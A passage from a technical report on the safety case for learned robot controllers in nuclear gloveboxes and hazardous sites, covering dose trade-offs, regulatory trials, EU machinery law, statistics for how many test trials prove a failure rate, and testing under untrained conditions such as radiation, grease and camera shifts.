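- If the arm breaches the glovebox, workers receive 500 in total. The chance of this in a full year's work is 1 in 500 for a remotely operated arm and 1 in 250 for a learned one.
- The site has enough trained operators to do only half the work remotely. Its staff would do the other half by hand.

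| Option | Routine dose | Average accident dose | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work by hand | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Remote arm for half, hand work for half | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Learned arm for all | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Remote arm for all, after training more operators | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The learned arm is more likely to cause an accident than the remote arm, but it is better overall than the remote arm with the staff available today, because it ends the hand work. A fully staffed remote arm would be better still. To justify choosing the learned arm, the site would have to show that training more operators would cost grossly more than avoiding the extra 1 person-millisievert a year is worth.

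The figure of 1 in 250 is also the one that a real site would find hardest to support, so it is more useful to calculate how bad the learned arm could be before it loses. If *p* is its yearly chance of a breach and *T* is the total for the alternative, the learned arm gives a lower dose when

2 + 500*p* < *T*

When the robot is compared with hand work, *p* must be below 1.4%, or about 1 in 71. The limit falls to 1 in 125 against the half-staffed remote arm and 1 in 500 against the fully staffed one. A supplier who compares a robot only with hand work is using the easiest target.

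An average dose can hide an unacceptable accident. If five workers shared the dose from the breach equally, each would receive 100 millisieverts, five times Britain's annual limit for radiation workers. Lower doses in ordinary years would not excuse this, so the site has to show separately that the accident is rare enough to tolerate. The example also leaves out cuts from sharp objects and the risk of leaving waste in ageing gloveboxes for longer, either of which could change the ranking.

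### What regulators have tried so far

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a possible use together before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a 2023 trial that included AI in a robotic glovebox. A larger project ended in March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reported the results in April. Participants found no fundamental reason the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing rules.

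That conclusion covers a narrow kind of AI. Every application used a network that was trained on labelled examples to do a single task with images and then frozen. None used a network to control a robot's movements. ONR states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and approval would depend on the detailed design.

The applications show how a site can use an imperfect network safely.

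- **Weld inspection.** A network would sort X-ray images of welds, and a specialist would review those with serious defects and a sample of the rest. The target is the industry's usual standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence.
- **Sludge.** A network would judge how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops. It has to be right about at least two drops in every three, and a person decides how far to fill the container.
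- **Waste sorting.** A network would pick out particular items by sight. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the existing manual process puts nothing in the wrong category. A conventional radiation detector would check the items the network picks.

In each case, another step can catch some of the network's mistakes before they do harm. Engineers have to match the check to the mistake. In the sorting example, a detector that examines only the items the network selected will not find the ones it missed. A robot arm leaves less room for such checks because no one can undo a mistake like puncturing a can, whereas someone can still move a wrongly sorted item to another bin.

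The participants organised their mock safety cases around three claims, which would also suit a glovebox arm: the team has defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. The third is easy to neglect, even though gripper pads wear, radiation degrades cameras, and someone may fit a brighter lamp. The 2023 trial gave ageing motors as an example of a change sites should watch for. After each change, the site has to decide how much testing to repeat.

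A site operator that buys a controller remains legally accountable for safety, but the supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret. The contract should therefore give the operator access to the evidence it needs. Moving a controller to a different job requires a new assessment, even if the job looks similar. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as the site gains experience.

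ONR says commissioned research has not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. But ONR now sees signs that a well-designed surrounding system could make some uses of AI safe enough.

British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to ONR's summary, these cover established engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system design, management over the system's life, and documentation of the safety argument. The paper sorts uses of AI by autonomy and by how serious a failure would be. It also warns that people may second-guess a good system, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it. It sets no acceptance threshold for a robot controller, so a site can use it to plan a safety case but not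 to prove that the case is sufficient.

### What an ignition certificate leaves out

A robot for an explosive atmosphere needs both explosion protection and a safety case for its behaviour. Suppose a manufacturer installs a worse walking controller in a certified inspection robot. The battery, motors and sealed housings stay the same, so the robot is no more likely to spark in normal use, and the basis for its certificate is unchanged. But it may now fall on stairs twice as often. It could knock a valve and release gas, or walk into an area where gas is always present and its certificate does not apply.

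Certifiers examine devices that prevent ignition, such as a switch that cuts the power when a pressurised housing leaks, but they do not assess whether the robot chooses a sensible route or grips the right handle. The safety case therefore has to include requirements such as keeping the robot inside the zones it is certified for and limiting hard falls, which could damage the joints of a flameproof box.

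### European machinery law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess certain learned systems that perform safety functions, such as a network that stops a robot arm when it detects a person nearby. A network that only moves the arm may not count as performing a safety function, even though a bad movement could hurt someone.

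The regulation refers to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, quotes a related requirement that manufacturers include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution after sale. This wording clearly fits a controller that continues to learn, but it fits a frozen one less well, so the manufacturer of a frozen controller should ask an assessment body early on whether the rule applies.

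The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed how this regulation relates to the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under that Act. The requirements for AI in machines will instead come through the machinery rules, which the Omnibus amended for this purpose.

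These rules exempt machinery designed for military or police use, which includes many bomb-disposal robots, and some machinery for nuclear installations. They apply in Northern Ireland, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms, but Great Britain has its own machinery regulations. At Sellafield, the safety case would remain the main hurdle for a glovebox arm with a learned controller. A chemical company in the EU that receives a new inspection robot after 20 January should ask the manufacturer which safety functions use learned software and who assessed them.

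## Counting trials: what a test record proves

Showing that a controller fails no more often than a site allows takes far more tests than most robot demonstrations include. The calculations below assume that the tests match the real job, with the same kinds of objects, lighting and starting positions in the same proportions. If they don't, even a long record without failures may prove very little.

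### A record with no failures

Suppose a robot arm moves a waste can n times without dropping it. Each move has the same probability p of failure, and no move affects the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a long run without failures would take remarkable luck. By convention, engineers rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that the record leaves open:

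p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long runs this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 100 moves without a failure, the arm could still be dropping 3% of its cans.

The table gives the number of trials needed, n, found by rearranging the formula. It also covers a test plan that allows one failure, where n is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. The times assume that trials take five minutes each and run day and night.

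| Failure probability to rule out | Trials, no failures | Time | Trials, one failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 473 | 39 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours | 4,742 | 395 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days | 47,437 | 165 days |

By this measure, the demonstrations in Section 5 prove little. The walking robot that completed a course five times out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time. Spot's 20 mine runs without an intervention rule out only failure rates above 14%. To meet the weld-inspection target in Section 6 (a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence), a network would have to find 29 out of 29 serious defects.

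The same method works for running hours. A robot that runs for T hours without failing has shown a mean time between failures of about T/3, so proving the 195 hours calculated in Section 3 would take about 584 failure-free hours.

The 95% means that a controller that fails once in 100 moves would pass the 299-trial test about one time in twenty. A controller that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how many bad controllers people submit for testing.

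The test can also reject a good controller. One that fails once in 1,000 moves, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Under the plan that allows one failure in 473 trials, its chance of passing rises to 92%. The longer plan takes about 14 more hours, which may be less time than retraining a controller that didn't need it.

### When some trials fail

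If a robot succeeds in 61 trials out of 100, its true success rate is probably near 61%, and a confidence interval shows how near. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a common version, the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of trials that succeeded, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 61 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 51% to 70%, so the robot might fail anywhere from 30% to 49% of the time.

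Robot researchers often run only ten trials of a task. Ten successes out of ten give an interval of 72% to 100%. The plug-inserting robot in Section 5 succeeded nine times out of ten, which gives an interval of 60% to 98%. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for general robot models, recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points. At a success rate near 50%, increasing the number of trials from 10 to 100 narrows the margin of error from about 30 points either way to about 10.

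An interval also shows whether a controller has met a requirement. The simulated delivery vehicle in Section 6 had to reach its destination at least 60% of the time, and it did so in 60.2% of 1,000 runs. The interval is 57% to 63%, so the vehicle may well fall short. It would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement.

### What resets or spoils the count

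Suppose the arm drops a can on trial 250 and the engineers retrain it. The count goes back to zero because the 249 earlier successes came from the old controller (Section 6). They may still be a reason to expect the new controller to do well, but they can't count as trials of it.

Restarting the count without changing the controller is worse. A controller that fails once in 100 moves will eventually produce 299 successes in a row if the testers restart the count after each failure. On average this takes about 1,900 trials, or a week of continuous testing. A report that included only the last 299 trials would show no failures.

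A developer can get the same effect by testing several controllers and submitting the best. If ten controllers each fail once in 100 moves, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 299-trial test. Developers can avoid this by choosing a controller first and then testing it again from zero.

Extending a test after a disappointing result also weakens it. Suppose the testers plan 299 trials, see one failure, and continue to 473 because the table allows one failure there. The controller now has two ways to pass, so one that fails once in 100 moves passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Stopping early when the results look good is also misleading, because almost any controller will have a run of good results at some point.

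The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous running can link trials. Suppose testers lay out 30 trays of waste and have the arm attempt each tray ten times. If a tray's layout determines whether the arm succeeds, the 300 attempts count as only 30 trials, and a perfect record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% instead of 1%.

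Long jobs create the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates a factory in which a robot does a series of jobs, each starting from whatever state the last one left. The paper therefore recommends counting whole runs as single trials, or correcting for the links between jobs. Similarly, when an arm empties a canister of 20 objects, the result is closer to one trial than to 20, because a badly placed first object can spoil the rest.

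### Favourable set-ups and what to report

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, show how much a result can depend on the starting position. They tested two shirt-folding controllers from five starting positions, and the controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both mostly failed from one position but always succeeded from three others, so testing only those three would have given a success rate of 100%.

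After a reorganisation of the laboratory, they ran the first controller eight more times from four of the same positions, and it failed every time. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from those positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400, so something in the room had almost certainly changed.

Even the meaning of success can be unclear. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success. The researchers recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that someone else judge the results.

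Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise testers comparing two controllers to alternate between them in the same session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. This prevents changes in daylight, or the evaluator's hopes, from favouring one controller. The test report should give the number of trials, the starting conditions, the test dates and a description of the failures.

Many published evaluations omit some of this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, notes that RoboArena, a comparison programme across seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each controller. The survey also quotes an earlier warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". A buyer should ask for the full log, including abandoned runs and the reason for each.

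A log can also record near misses, which a count of successes leaves out. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose writing a rule in a formal language and having software calculate how close each run came to breaking it. For the arm in Section 6, which must stay at least 60 mm from a frame, the log could record the closest approach in each trial. An arm that never came within 100 mm and one that twice passed at 61 mm would both have perfect records, but an engineer would want to investigate the second.

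### Comparing two controllers with fewer trials

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are clear. Because repeated checks give the tester more chances to stop during a lucky run, the test requires stronger evidence from the start.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that compares two controllers by their successes and failures. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring one controller better, say 5%. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the planned trials. After each pair of trials, it declares a winner only if the chance of a false result so far is within the share allotted by then.

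Researchers applied STEP, a sequential method for comparing robot controllers, to 50 trials each of two controllers for folding a towel, which had succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP would have identified the better one after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number chosen beforehand. But when two general robot models put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials of each were not enough to determine which was better. Across the researchers' tests, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

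Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how boldly the method bets on a difference. If ξ is 0.5, a complete success against a complete failure multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20, which would take eight such wins in a row. If the new controller is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. (The real method adjusts ξ as results come in.)

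On five real robot tasks, N-SCORE needed 286 trials instead of the 500 in the original fixed plan. On five simulated tasks, it needed 598 instead of 2,000. In an apple-cutting task, it detected a difference between the controllers after 29 trials of each, while methods that counted only complete successes could not detect one in 50.

If glovebox trials are scored with partial credit, a controller that carries a can nine-tenths of the way and then drops it should not outscore one that stops safely at the start. The scoring rules would have to give zero for any dangerous outcome or treat such outcomes separately. Both methods also assume that trials are independent, and they can show which controller is better but not whether either is good enough. They would suit a comparison between a learned controller and the best conventional one, which is missing from Section 5.

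### Adding simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its errors carry over into the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. In its simpler form, the estimate is

real score ≈ average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

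Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 82%. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in this correction.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato, using about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. By their count, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without a simulator to reach the same precision.

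The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. With π0, a general robot model, the method saved over 20% of real trials when simulated and real scores were moderately correlated. On an easier set of starting positions, the scores were almost uncorrelated and the method saved no trials. It helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a different paper with a similar title, uses the same statistical correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones.

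This correction cannot prove that failures are very rare. By the formula for a record with no failures, simulation and reality could still disagree in nearly 5% of cases even if 60 paired trials agree perfectly. Bringing that possible disagreement rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 matching pairs. Each pair includes a real trial, so the site would need as many real trials as it would without a simulator.

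### Failures too rare to test for

Testing for a dropped-can rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 250 hours, which a site could manage. Testing for severe accidents is much harder. In Section 6's invented example, the learned arm beat the half-staffed remote arm only if its yearly chance of breaching the glovebox was below 1 in 125. Showing that by testing alone would take one arm 373 years of work without a breach, or 373 identical arms one year without a breach.

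Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

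Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from the improvement after each repair. In one program, removing faults one by one had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Repeatedly retraining a controller raises the same difficulty, and retraining may also make the controller worse.

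Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, such as good engineering practice and backup systems. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these could still fall several orders of magnitude short of the reliability required. Their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), said that the basic message of the first still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment was correct and could recognise a wrong answer.

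They also rejected a single fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A simple circuit that cuts an arm's power can be tested thousands of times a day, while a controller that sorts waste needs a fresh tray for each test. It therefore makes sense to put the most demanding safety requirements on the parts that are easiest to test.

### Using earlier evidence

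Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by using what engineers already know. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the trials. Unlike the 95% in the earlier tests, the result is the probability that this particular controller is reliable enough. But an overly optimistic prior can largely determine that result before anyone runs a test.

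Conservative Bayesian methods ask the assessor for only a small part of the prior and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a certain failure cannot happen at all. The worst case puts the remaining 10% on exactly the failure probability that the site wants to rule out. If θ is the prior confidence and b that failure probability, the doubt left after n trials without a failure is

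(1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table gives the number of trials that brings this down to 5%.

| Prior confidence that the failure cannot happen | Trials to rule out 1 in 100 | Trials to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No prior used | 299 | 2,995 |
| 50% | 293 | 2,943 |
| 80% | 156 | 1,558 |
| 90% | 75 | 747 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The prior eliminates almost no trials at 50%, three-quarters of them at 90%, and all of them at 95%. An assessor who accepts the shorter test therefore has to examine the evidence for the prior as closely as the test results.

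Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, applied a conservative method to a simulated underwater robot that turned valves. They assumed 90% prior confidence that muddy water could not lead to a catastrophic failure. After 49 simulated missions without a catastrophic failure, they estimated its probability at no more than 3.2 in 100,000 each time the risk arose. They had set the probability in the simulation to 1 in 100,000, so the estimate erred on the safe side. However, their prior was wrong, because the simulation did allow catastrophic failure, and the method will not always give a safe estimate when the prior is wrong.

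Given the difficulties described in Section 6, it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a failure is impossible for a neural network. Such confidence is more plausible for a short conventional program that stops the arm near a window, because engineers can analyse every line. Even then, they need evidence to derive a probability from good practice. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to check whether such confidence leads to sound predictions.

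Bayesian calculations also usually assume that trials are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) included doubts about this assumption in the calculation, using a nuclear plant's protection system as an example. They found that taking independence for granted can make the results extremely optimistic, because unreliable software may pass a long series of similar tests.

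*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who suspects the tests are correlated may gain no confidence from more tests without failures, because the record fits an unreliable system given repetitive tests as well as it fits a reliable system. A few failures can sometimes increase confidence by making repetitive testing a less likely explanation. Otherwise, the paper advises assessors to find stronger evidence of reliability before they start testing.

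## Testing for conditions that were not in the training data

The trial counts in Section 7 are valid only if the test conditions match those of the job. They rarely match in a damaged reactor or a mine after an explosion, because nobody knows beforehand everything the robot will encounter. Engineers can still find out which changes in conditions make a controller fail and how badly, and site operators can keep the robot away from untested conditions.

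### What these places do to a controller

Some conditions alter the readings that a controller receives. Others alter what the robot does when the controller commands a movement.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Radiation speckle | White dots hide real edges and create false ones, so software misplaces objects |
| Browned lens or failing camera | The picture dims, then disappears |
| Dust, smoke or steam | Distant objects fade, and a laser scanner may report the cloud as a wall |
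| Water | Drops blur part of the view, and submerged objects look nearer than they are |
| Grease, mud or wet metal | Feet and tracks slip, and objects slide out of the gripper |
| Corroded or melted objects | Shapes match no training example, and parts crumble or turn out to be stuck fast |
| Worn joints or gripper pads | The arm stops short of its target, or the grip is weaker than expected |
| Dragging cable | A steady pull slows the robot and turns it off course |
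| Lost sensor | The controller receives a blank, frozen or missing reading |

A camera may not reveal a change in friction. Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a 2 kg can. Friction holds the can if 2μF is at least the can's weight, where F is the force from each finger and μ is the friction coefficient. Each finger has to press with about 20 newtons if the metal is dry (μ = 0.5) and about 65 newtons if it is greasy (μ = 0.15). A controller trained to squeeze dry cans with 30 newtons will drop the greasy one, even if the two look identical.

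Radiation can also degrade a picture so that software can't use it but a person still can. Khanam, Aslam and colleagues (2021) tested cheap cameras of the type that an inspection robot had carried at Sellafield, in *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection*. They photographed a printed chessboard before irradiation, and again under gamma rays after each camera had absorbed 100 grays. The dose rates ran from 44 to 175 grays an hour, a range that includes the corrected figure of 80 for Fukushima's Unit 2.

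Navigation software often tracks a robot's position by matching corners and other sharp features between pictures. Under radiation, the number of matches fell by 97% to 99.6% because the software mistook speckle for corners. The researchers judged the pictures good enough for surveillance but useless for this kind of navigation.

The experiment probably overstates the loss for video. Each exposure lasted 1.3 seconds, about 40 times as long as a frame at 30 frames a second, so it collected far more speckle. The researchers also used a clean picture matched with itself as the baseline, and even two separate clean photographs would match less well than that. Still, pictures that an operator can use may not be good enough for software that replaces the operator.

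### Why a clean record does not carry over

Let p be the failure rate in the conditions that engineers tested, r the failure rate outside them, and q the share of the robot's use that falls outside. The overall failure rate is

(1 − q)p + qr

Suppose a controller fails at 1 in 1,000 tasks in tested conditions (p = 0.001). If 2% of its tasks fall outside those conditions (q = 0.02) and it fails at 30% of them (r = 0.3), its overall failure rate is 0.00098 + 0.006, or about 0.7%. That is seven times the tested rate, and 86% of the failures come from the tasks outside tested conditions. Eliminating every failure in tested conditions would lower the overall rate only to 0.6%.

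The table keeps p at 0.1% and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of use outside tested conditions | Fails 5% of the time there | Fails 30% | Fails 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| 2% | 0.20% | 0.70% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 9.1% |

The same test record is compatible with every figure in the table, and a site seldom knows which figure applies. It may be able to estimate q for routine work. For example, a glovebox team that has opened hundreds of canisters can count how many held something unlike the test objects. A team working inside a melted reactor has very little data for estimating q, because robots have been inside only a few times.

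The value of r is even harder to estimate, because it applies only to untested conditions. Testers can fill a room with steam and measure how often the controller fails there, but steam is then a tested condition, so r no longer covers it.

A cautious approach is to assume that the controller always fails outside the tested conditions. The overall failure rate is then at most the failure rate in tested conditions plus the fraction of use outside them. If the site can accept an overall failure rate of 0.2% and the tested rate is 0.1%, no more than 0.1% of the robot's use may be outside the tested conditions. The site can enforce this limit by restricting where the robot may go, provided there is a way to detect when it has left the tested conditions (Section 9).

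Developers often test a model on examples set aside from its training data. Adelard points out that this cannot expose a gap that both sets share. Its example is a model for medical X-rays that learns to recognise the name of the hospital on the image, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. The model would do well on test images from the same collection. A glovebox controller could similarly learn to find cans by the shadows from one lamp.

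### How far success falls

Several recent experiments measured the effect of changing one condition. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four learned controllers on a small real robot arm before and after dimming the light. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also dimmed the light and, separately, changed the camera's view. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried twelve changes on real robots, including raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the textures of simulated tables and walls.

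| Change | Trials after the change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cut from 519 to 45 lux | 40 real | 50% | 48% |
| Light cut from about 300 to 27 lux | 50 real | 98% | 92% |
| Camera view rotated by about 13° | 50 real | 98% | 22% |
| Table height changed | Part of a series of over 500 real trials | About 65% | About 10% |
| New table and wall textures | 1,500 simulated | 75% | 8% |

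Dim light had little effect in Cowling's experiment because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. Although the room had less than a tenth of its former light, the picture from the fixed camera was only 3% darker and the one from the wrist camera 19% darker, so the test barely changed what the controllers received. Cowling recommends comparing the pictures with those used in training, and locking the exposure when the aim is to test the controller itself. A buyer whose robot will use automatic exposure can test with the exposure both locked and automatic, since the camera's adjustment has limits too.

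Cowling also ran one block of ten trials twice by mistake. The controller succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance. Ten trials per condition can therefore reveal only very large effects.

Other lighting changes can do more harm. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes 1,000 real trials under six unfamiliar settings of a coloured LED panel. Under everyday lighting, a basic controller's success dropped sharply except when the light was merely dim. In *RoboLab*'s simulated tests, by contrast, general robot models still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when shadows moved or the brightness changed 500-fold. A robot in a dark reactor carries its own lamp, which throws moving shadows and lights up steam, so its makers would have to test it under those conditions.

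Camera position matters more consistently. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six general models in simulation. Average success was 58% after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot. The model that scored best in ordinary conditions fell to 74% across all the changes, while one that had ranked below several others kept 85%, so a buyer relying on the ordinary score would have chosen the less robust model.

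After a repair such as the 2024 camera replacement on Fukushima's fuel sampler, the new camera may point a few degrees away from where the old one did. An operator can get used to the change, but a learned controller might fail most of its tasks, so staff would need to measure the new camera's position and repeat at least some tests before using the robot again.

Clutter can be just as damaging, and a canister of mixed waste consists almost entirely of it. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compared learned controllers on three tasks in two cluttered scenes. The best completed 94 of 162 trials, while two others completed 9 and 14. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested simulator-trained controllers on real arms and found that stray objects on the table reduced success the most and lighting the least.

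### Changing one thing, or several

Varying one factor at a time shows which change caused a failure. The most thorough recent example is *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which kept the tasks the same and altered only the simulated robot. It tested eleven factors, including moved cameras, worn gripper pads, movements that were too strong or too weak, and errors in the calibration between camera and arm. Each factor had five levels of severity, with 500 trials per model in each condition.

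Across eight models, success fell from 93% with an unaltered robot to 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle one and 51% at the most severe. Moving the fixed camera reduced success the most.

Random errors in the arm position reported to the models made no difference. One model still succeeded 97% of the time when the reported position was completely wrong, which suggests that it located the arm from camera images. But when the researchers added a 2 cm error to the motor controller's estimate, which made the arm itself move incorrectly, success fell from 96% to 47%. A model that relies this heavily on cameras would have little other information to use if they went dark, as they did on the cleaning robot in Unit 2.

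Tests for losing a sensor are easy to add. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) blocks the view of the gripper, corrupts frames at chosen moments, and replaces one camera's picture with a constant image or the other camera's picture. *RoboPRO* (2026) adds clutter and camera vibration.

Tests that vary one condition at a time miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Radiation Degradation Study on HD Camera Based on CMOS Image Sensor*, found that gamma rays affected dark parts of a picture more than bright parts. A controller could therefore pass a test in dim light without radiation and another in good light with radiation, then fail in dim light with radiation. The finding also suggests that a stronger lamp might help.

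Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, since eleven factors with two settings each give 2,048 combinations. However, seven well-chosen set-ups are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. If the controller fails in one of them, engineers can test the factors separately to find the cause. This plan can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as steam, speckle and a worn gripper. Each set-up also needs repeated trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 trials without a failure in each set-up, or 2,093 in total.

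### Searching for failures

A simulator lets engineers search for failures deliberately. They choose which conditions to vary, such as the position of a can, the friction and the strength of the lamp. After each run, software scores how close the robot came to a failure, for example by its smallest distance from the window, and then tries new settings near those that brought it closest. In the delivery-vehicle example in Section 6, starting the vehicle near the obstacle exposed a weakness that hundreds of ordinary runs had missed.

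Each failure that a search finds gives engineers something to fix, if they can reproduce it on the real robot. But the search does not measure how often the robot will fail, because it deliberately concentrates on bad cases. Finding no failures is also only weak evidence that the robot is reliable, because the search may not have been able to vary the dangerous factor.

Majumdar and colleagues searched without a simulator. They took real pictures from a robot's cameras and had an image-editing model change them, for instance by adding a person or altering the background. They then measured how far each edited picture was from ordinary ones, using the controller's own internal representation of the images. The predicted success rate is

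predicted success = 1 − share of edited pictures that look abnormal

The threshold for "abnormal" comes from ordinary pictures. If the controller normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that 35% of ordinary pictures exceed. If 90% of the pictures with a new background exceed it, the predicted success rate with that background is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials and found average errors of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would hurt performance more than having a person stand nearby, which the researchers note is counterintuitive. It is an easy way to decide what to test first, but its errors are too large for it to serve as evidence of a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It also relies on edited images, which cannot show that a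 can is greasy.

### What simulators get wrong

Contact is hard to simulate because small errors in position cause large errors in force. If the contact between two parts has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, pushing them together by an extra 0.1 mm adds 10 newtons, and an extra millimetre adds 100. A simulator that places a can within a millimetre of its true position may look accurate on screen but still be wrong about whether the can dents. Simulators also commonly use a single friction value for each pair of surfaces, but a real can may be rusty on one side and oily on the other.

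Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report a related problem with a robot arm for catching debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, including where it should touch the object and how hard. Some that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test rig.

**Debris** is also hard to simulate because engineers may know little about its properties. To simulate the deposits on the Unit 2 rail, they would have needed to know the deposits' weight, strength and stickiness. Photographs show little of this, and TEPCO did not test deposits in the Unit 2 vessel by touch until 2019. Engineers can instead simulate a range of guessed values, but a controller that copes with every simulated deposit may still encounter a real one outside that range.

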